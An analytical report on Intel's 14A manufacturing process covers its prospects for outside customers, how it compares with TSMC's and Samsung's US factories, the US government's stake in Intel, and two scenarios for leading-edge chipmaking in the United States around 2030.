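The best evidence of an outside customer is a signed contract, but the one Intel has announced is for a different node. On 18 November 2026 Tan told a conference in Austin that "we just signed the first customer" for 18A. He did not name the customer, so any name attached to the contract is a guess. Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, then clarified on social media that the contract was for 18A-P, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) also gives 18A-P as the node. "First" presumably means the first commercial customer, since Tan's 2025 memo had already described the US government as an 18A customer.

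The contract helps 14A indirectly. If Intel delivers, it will have a record of making another company's advanced chip on time, and the customer will have engineers who know Intel's tools. But 18A-P entered risk production in June 2026 and does not depend on High-NA scanners or on 14A's new power delivery. A company can be satisfied with 18A-P and never move to 14A.

In April 2026 Intel said that multiple customers were actively evaluating its technology and helping to define it, and by July Tan was "increasingly confident" that 14A would be competitive. Executives face legal consequences for misleading investors, so the talks with customers are almost certainly real, though they may not lead to orders.

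A prospective customer's public remarks would also be stronger evidence than an outsider's report. Elon Musk has talked about Terafab, a chip factory project for Tesla and SpaceX, which could need a leading-edge process. But a stated ambition does not commit either company to volumes, prices or dates, and Intel reported no 14A order from either in October.

The longest list of possible customers comes from the investment bank Piper Sandler, which in September 2026 named eight companies that were evaluating 14A, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026). The list is plausible, since these are among the largest designers of advanced chips and most of them would want to know what 14A can do. But for the same reason, their interest is weak evidence that they will buy. Evaluating a node takes a small team and some test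 circuits, and a company that never intends to leave TSMC can still use the evaluation to negotiate a better price.

The eight companies would also need different things from 14A. Apple and Qualcomm make phone processors, which are small enough to suit both a new process and High-NA's half-size field. Nvidia's largest AI chips suit neither, so it might start with a smaller product. AMD already builds processors from small dies, but it is Intel's closest competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own server chips but also buy Intel's. The first 14A order from any of these companies is therefore more likely to be for a small chip, or one part of a larger product, than for a flagship AI processor.

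Packaging deals can add to the confusion about who is a 14A customer. Rojas reports an expanded agreement between Intel and Microsoft's Azure cloud business involving EMIB, Intel's method of connecting several dies in one package. A customer can have its dies made at TSMC and still buy this service from Intel. Packaging brings in revenue and builds a relationship with the customer, but it does not use 14A manufacturing capacity.

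### Reasons to hesitate

Intel's record is the obvious problem. The company concedes in its annual report that it has had delays with new processes and has limited experience as a foundry. In response, it points to 18A, where second-quarter output was about 25% above target and yields were ahead of plan, and to early defect data on 14A. This is a good answer on manufacturing but a less convincing one on service, because Intel's own designers can adapt to a difficult process in ways that an outside company may not accept.

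A leading-edge chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to design, and the work does not transfer easily to another foundry. Intel, which buys tiles from TSMC, warns that replacing one would mean redesigning it, with a substantial delay. Intel is building and testing a library of ready-made circuit blocks to reduce the design work for 14A customers, but a customer that wants to keep TSMC as a fallback still has to pay for a second design.

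Many potential customers also compete with Intel. They would have to give it confidential designs and trust it to share out capacity fairly. Intel recognises both concerns in its annual report, and Tan has promised to earn customers' trust through consistent execution. But the reason for the July commitment makes the concern about capacity worse. If Intel's processors are selling faster than it can make them, an outside customer will want a contract that stops Intel from putting its own chips first.

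Finally, TSMC is a reliable supplier with a comparable node in A14, and most of these companies have worked with it for years. Tan says 14A will be competitive on performance, power, density, cost and schedule. Even if he is right, that may not be enough, because a customer needs some gain to justify the risk of moving.

### Reasons to sign

Scarce capacity may provide that gain. Tan expects the shortage of leading-edge wafers to last for the foreseeable future, and a customer that cannot get enough from TSMC may accept a less familiar supplier. But Intel is short of capacity too. James (2026) notes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that the company cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel is responding by increasing capital spending, including ordering tools early and building clean rooms faster. Outside customers are still unlikely to get 14A chips in volume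 before about 2029, so they would be signing because they expect the shortage to last that long, or as a precaution in case it does.

A second supplier is valuable even without a shortage, because it reduces a company's exposure to a fire, an earthquake or a war at any one supplier and gives the company more bargaining power. Besides Intel, only TSMC and Samsung offer processes at or near the leading edge. Intel presents itself as a third option and argued in July that it could supply wafers, advanced packaging and design help together. The benefit is largest for a company that already makes enough chips to afford two versions of a design.

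Location matters for similar reasons. Tan cited "resilient supply" when he introduced the November contract, and Intel points out that it is the only company that both develops leading-edge processes and manufactures on them in volume in the United States. A customer worried about Taiwan or tariffs may pay extra for that, although TSMC's factories in Arizona offer some of the same protection.

Intel said in January that it expected firmer customer decisions between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. Almost half of that period had passed by early December without a 14A announcement. This is only mild evidence against Intel, because outside customers have had the October design kit for only about two months. Having no announcement by the end of June 2027 would be a worse sign. It would not stop the 2028 launch, but Intel would be building 14A capacity based almost entirely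 on its forecast for its own processors.

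## What 14A would add to leading-edge chipmaking in the United States

The United States will probably have several leading-edge factories in 2030 whatever happens to 14A, because TSMC and Samsung are building them there. 14A would add a newer process than those factories are likely to be running by then, and it would keep a US company developing leading-edge processes. The case for publicly funding it rests mainly on that development work, since foreign companies can do much of the manufacturing.

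### Location, ownership and research

"US leading-edge capacity" can mean factories on US soil, manufacturing by US-owned companies, or process research in the United States. Each protects against a different risk. A war over Taiwan would not reach a factory in Arizona, whoever owns it. A US owner is subject to US law and political pressure when it decides what to build and which customers to serve in a shortage. A country that does its own research can move to the next node without waiting for a foreign company to bring it there.

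| | Factory in the US | Owner | Where the process comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14A | Yes | US | Oregon |
| TSMC in Arizona | Yes | Taiwanese | Taiwan |
| Samsung in Texas | Yes | South Korean | South Korea |

Intel stresses this distinction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* (2026), Naga Chandrasekaran said that research is the difference between technologies "made in America" and those that are "truly American-made". An Intel fact sheet (2025) calls the company the only advanced chipmaker that keeps its research and intellectual property in the United States. That is roughly right for leading-edge logic. IBM also researches new transistors in New York State, but it has no factory that could make them in volume. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion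 Expansion* (2026), but it still develops its new nodes in Taiwan.

Even with 14A, the United States would still depend on the Netherlands for High-NA scanners and on Germany for their mirrors. James also notes that the investment company Brookfield holds 49% of the venture behind Intel's two newest Arizona factories.

### Where Intel would make 14A

Intel develops its new processes at D1X, a complex in Hillsboro, Oregon, where it also keeps its High-NA scanners. It makes most of its 18A wafers at Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, which became fully operational in October 2025. Chandrasekaran has said that Fab 52 can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or about 43,000 a month, which James describes as more than the capacity of TSMC's first two Arizona factories combined. In June 2026 Fab 52 was running below capacity, with part of it idle while Intel limited production until yields improved.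 By comparison, all of Intel's US factories together made just over a million wafers in 2024, before 18A entered volume production.

Intel has not said which factory will make 14A in volume in 2028, and Tan and Zinsner named none when they announced the commitment in July. James lists Oregon for the 2028 target, and Intel also made the early 18A wafers there while it prepared its Arizona site. But D1X, the Oregon factory, is a development site with limited room for volume production.

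Fab 62, next to Fab 52, is the obvious place to expand. Intel began installing tools there in October 2026 and expects production by late 2028. It had not disclosed the factory's node or wafer capacity, according to the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel megkezdte a Fab 62 berendezését* (2026). James suggests that Fab 62 could make 14A if Ohio is not ready, or more 18A if customers want that first. Intel will most likely start 14A production in Oregon in 2028 and expand into Fab 62 from about 2029, though this is an inference. To make 14A in Arizona, Intel would have to install High-NA scanners there or use the low-NA version of the process.

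Intel has designated its Ohio site for 14A and later nodes, but it will open too late for the 14A launch. Intel announced the project, in Licking County near Columbus, in January 2022 and expected the first factory to start operating in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed that to 2030 or 2031, with the second factory to follow in 2032, according to Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025). By then, crews had worked more than 6.4 million hours and poured over 200,000 cubic yards of concrete, according to Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025). Intel was short of money and committed customers, and it chose to build slowly.

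The Ohio dates have held since then. Vugrincic's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Intel still called the site a "critical part" of its long-term strategy while adjusting the timing to customer demand. Two months later workers installed a major steel truss, and EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) gave 2030 and 2031 as the completion years for the two buildings.

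These dates do not conflict with volume production of 14A in 2028, because Intel doesn't need Ohio to launch the node, though it would need the extra capacity if 14A sold well enough to fill the space in Oregon and Arizona. The Ohio site has room for up to eight factories, and Intel has kept the option of speeding up the work.

### TSMC's and Samsung's US plants

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including $100 billion that it added in July 2026 for at least four more factories (James, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, 2026). On 4 December it broke ground on its fifth factory there. The US dates and nodes for TSMC in the table come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the Taiwanese start dates come from TSMC.

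| Plant | Node | Volume production in the US | Volume production at home | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | N4 | Late 2024 | 2022 | Over two years |
| TSMC Arizona, second | N3 | Second half of 2027 | Late 2022 | Nearly five years |
| TSMC Arizona, third | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade | N2 in late 2025 | Up to four or five years for N2 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth | Not assigned | No date | – | – |
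| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | 2026, as planned in 2025 | Late 2025 | About a year, if on time |

TSMC may bring N2 to Arizona sooner than its target suggests. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the company will start moving equipment into the second factory in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. If the third factory then takes as long as the second to reach volume production, it will be making N2 chips around the second half of 2028. The lag would then be about three years, and TSMC would start N2 in Arizona about when Intel starts 14A.

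A14, TSMC's closest equivalent to 14A, will take longer. TSMC expects to run it in Phoenix eventually but has given no year. The first Arizona factory took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, the fifth would reach volume production in mid-2030, two years after A14 enters production in Taiwan. TSMC could equip an earlier building for A14 instead but has not announced plans to. 14A would therefore probably be the only process of its generation in volume production in the United States for at least a year or two.

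Samsung's plant at Taylor, near Austin, is also years behind its first schedule, which had production starting in 2024. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to 2033, and Elon Musk said it was for Tesla's AI6 chip, to be built at Taylor. 14A has no large named customer. When Samsung disclosed the contract, it planned to begin operations at Taylor in 2026, although a plant usually needs several quarters after opening to reach high volume.

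Another producer may emerge in Texas. The Terafab project will license 14A from Intel, and Musk's team will build and run the factory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Intel reaffirmed the deal in October (Shilov, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, 2026). Unlike a foundry customer, a licensee makes the chips in its own factory. The licence would spread 14A's development cost over more wafers but would not fill Intel's factories. In June, James expected even test production to be years away.

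### The argument that the United States needs 14A

TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips in Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. A war or blockade could cut off the supply of processors for phones, servers and AI data centres within weeks. *Intel Ohio One*, an article on an investment site, reaches the standard conclusion that the United States must move some advanced production away from a potential conflict in Asia.

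TSMC's Arizona factories do part of that job, but they depend on Taiwan for new processes and for many of the engineers who know how to fix the existing ones. In a long conflict, they could perhaps keep making N3 and N2 chips but would have no newer process to move to. Intel would continue developing new processes in Oregon.

Packaging, the step that turns a finished wafer into usable processors, strengthens this argument. Intel has been stacking dies in volume in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, since 2024, while TSMC only began early construction work on its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. Until that plant opens, some advanced chips made in Arizona may still have to cross the Pacific to be packaged.

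Stopping 14A would also be hard to undo, as Intel has warned investors. A later government that wanted a US-owned process would have to pay to rebuild the team as well as the factory. Chip designers would lose a possible alternative to TSMC and Samsung.

Defence is a weaker reason to support 14A in particular. The Department of Defense chose Intel for Secure Enclave, a programme to make leading-edge chips for the government in a protected part of Intel's US factories. But military systems use few chips compared with phones or data centres, and they often stay in service for decades. 18A can meet most military needs for years. The government needs Intel's factories to stay open, and 14A helps mainly by keeping Intel's commercial products competitive.

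AI chips are a better argument, because they are made in large volumes and their designers want the newest process for its lower power use. But 14A's early output will go mostly to Intel's own processors, so at first it would relieve a shortage of AI accelerators only indirectly, by letting Intel make chips it might otherwise order from TSMC.

### The argument that TSMC and Samsung are enough

Most of the security benefit comes from having factories in the country, and TSMC is building more of those than anyone else. EconoTimes reports that TSMC plans to have between six and more than ten advanced-logic factories. Customers are already using the first. Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, although many may be small, and a single device can contain several. AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on TSMC's 2 nm process in Phoenix and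 to use A14 there later.

The lag also matters less than it appears to in the table. An AI data centre can run well on chips one generation old, as most do today, and in an emergency a steady supply of N2 chips would be worth far more than a small supply of 14A chips. Critics of the argument for 14A can reasonably say that a country with N2 production in Arizona and 2 nm production in Texas has dealt with its most urgent risk.

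Public money can also sustain a poor process. Intel Foundry still loses money, and Hsiao (2026) writes in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that progress on process technology is an incomplete measure of its recovery. If 14A turned out slower or more expensive than A14, a government that had tied its security policy to Intel would find it hard to withdraw its support. It might press US companies to use 14A, which would make their products worse.

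These objections are strong on chip supply but don't settle the case for research. No planned TSMC or Samsung plant would replace Oregon as a place that develops new nodes. The value of keeping that work in Oregon depends on how likely a break with Taiwan is and how long it would last, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. The risk of supporting a bad process is also lower than it was in 2025, because Intel now expects its own processors to use much of 14A's capacity.

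### The government's stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Almost none of this was new support. James breaks the total down into $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants, and in return it got much of the money sooner. Intel (2025) reported receiving $5.7 billion in the third quarter.

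The government paid $20.47 a share, according to the Arizona Technology Council (2025), for about 433 million shares. Two months later the shares closed at $38.16, which would have made the full stake worth about $16.5 billion. Intel holds some of the shares in escrow and releases them as it receives the Secure Enclave money. The gain is good for taxpayers but is weak evidence about 14A, since investors were valuing the whole company.

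Intel's announcement and regulatory filings of August 2025 also describe warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The government can buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%. At a share price of $38.16 the government would gain

240.5 million × ($38.16 − $20) = about $4.4 billion,

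largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. This discourages Intel from selling control of the foundry. It does nothing to stop Intel from keeping the whole foundry and ending development at 18A-P.

The rest of the agreement doesn't require Intel to build 14A either. The government has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters. The revised deal removed the construction milestones in Intel's original grant, so the money now depends less on building factories. Intel must still meet its Secure Enclave obligations, and it still faces limits on using the funds for dividends or share buybacks and on expanding in certain countries. As the owner of a tenth of the company, the government can still put pressure on Intel, but Intel has no contractual obligation to comply.

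### Tax credits and tariffs

The largest current incentive for new factories is a tax credit worth 35% of the qualifying investment, available only if construction begins by 31 December 2026. On a $20 billion factory that qualified in full, the credit would be worth $7 billion. Intel's Fab 62 and its first two Ohio factories were under construction well before the deadline. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory less than four weeks before the deadline, which may have influenced the timing. Foreign companies that build in the United States can also claim the credit, so it gives Intel no advantage over TSMC or Samsung.

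Tariffs have had a similar effect. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempting those going into US data centres. This gave most chip designers little immediate reason to move production, although the proclamation also raised the possibility of wider tariffs. Under a trade agreement with Taiwan the same week, a Taiwanese chipmaker building US capacity could import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of those wider tariffs during construction. A designer that wants protection from tariffs can therefore stay with TSMC.

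### Two cases for 2030

The table shows what the published schedules imply for about 2030. The entries are inferences, except where a company has announced the node and date.

| Site | 14A reaches volume in 2028 | Intel stops 14A |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, Oregon | Some 14A; development of the next node | 18A support; little or no work on new nodes |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A and 18A-P at Fab 52; probably 14A at Fab 62 | 18A and 18A-P, possibly at both |
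| Intel, Ohio | First factory starting 14A or close to it | Probably abandoned |
| TSMC, Arizona | N4, N3, N2 and A16; perhaps the first A14 | The same nodes, with some orders from Intel |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | 2 nm |
| Terafab, Texas | Perhaps early 14A under licence | No 14A; a new process or a different use for the site |

If 14A succeeds, Intel's own products will probably still take most of the output in 2030, with outside customers in their first or second year of volume production. If Fab 62 matches Fab 52's capacity and runs only 14A, it would start about 43,000 wafers a month. At Intel's target of 1.3 times the density of 18A, those wafers would hold as much circuitry as about 56,000 18A wafers. A two-year delay would remove much of the advantage, because TSMC could by then be making A14 in Phoenix.

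If Intel stops 14A, US output of leading-edge wafers might not fall much at first, because Fab 62 can run 18A and TSMC's expansion does not depend on Intel. But Intel would have to send its most advanced designs elsewhere, mainly to TSMC, where it would compete with Apple, AMD and Nvidia for capacity. TSMC would make some of those chips in Arizona, but it would probably make any that needed its A14 process in Taiwan. As 18A aged, Intel would also have fewer products to fill its own factories.

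The difference between the two cases would grow after 2030. If Intel had 14A in production, it could pay for a successor and manufacture it in Ohio. Otherwise, the United States would get each new node only when TSMC or Samsung decided to bring it there.
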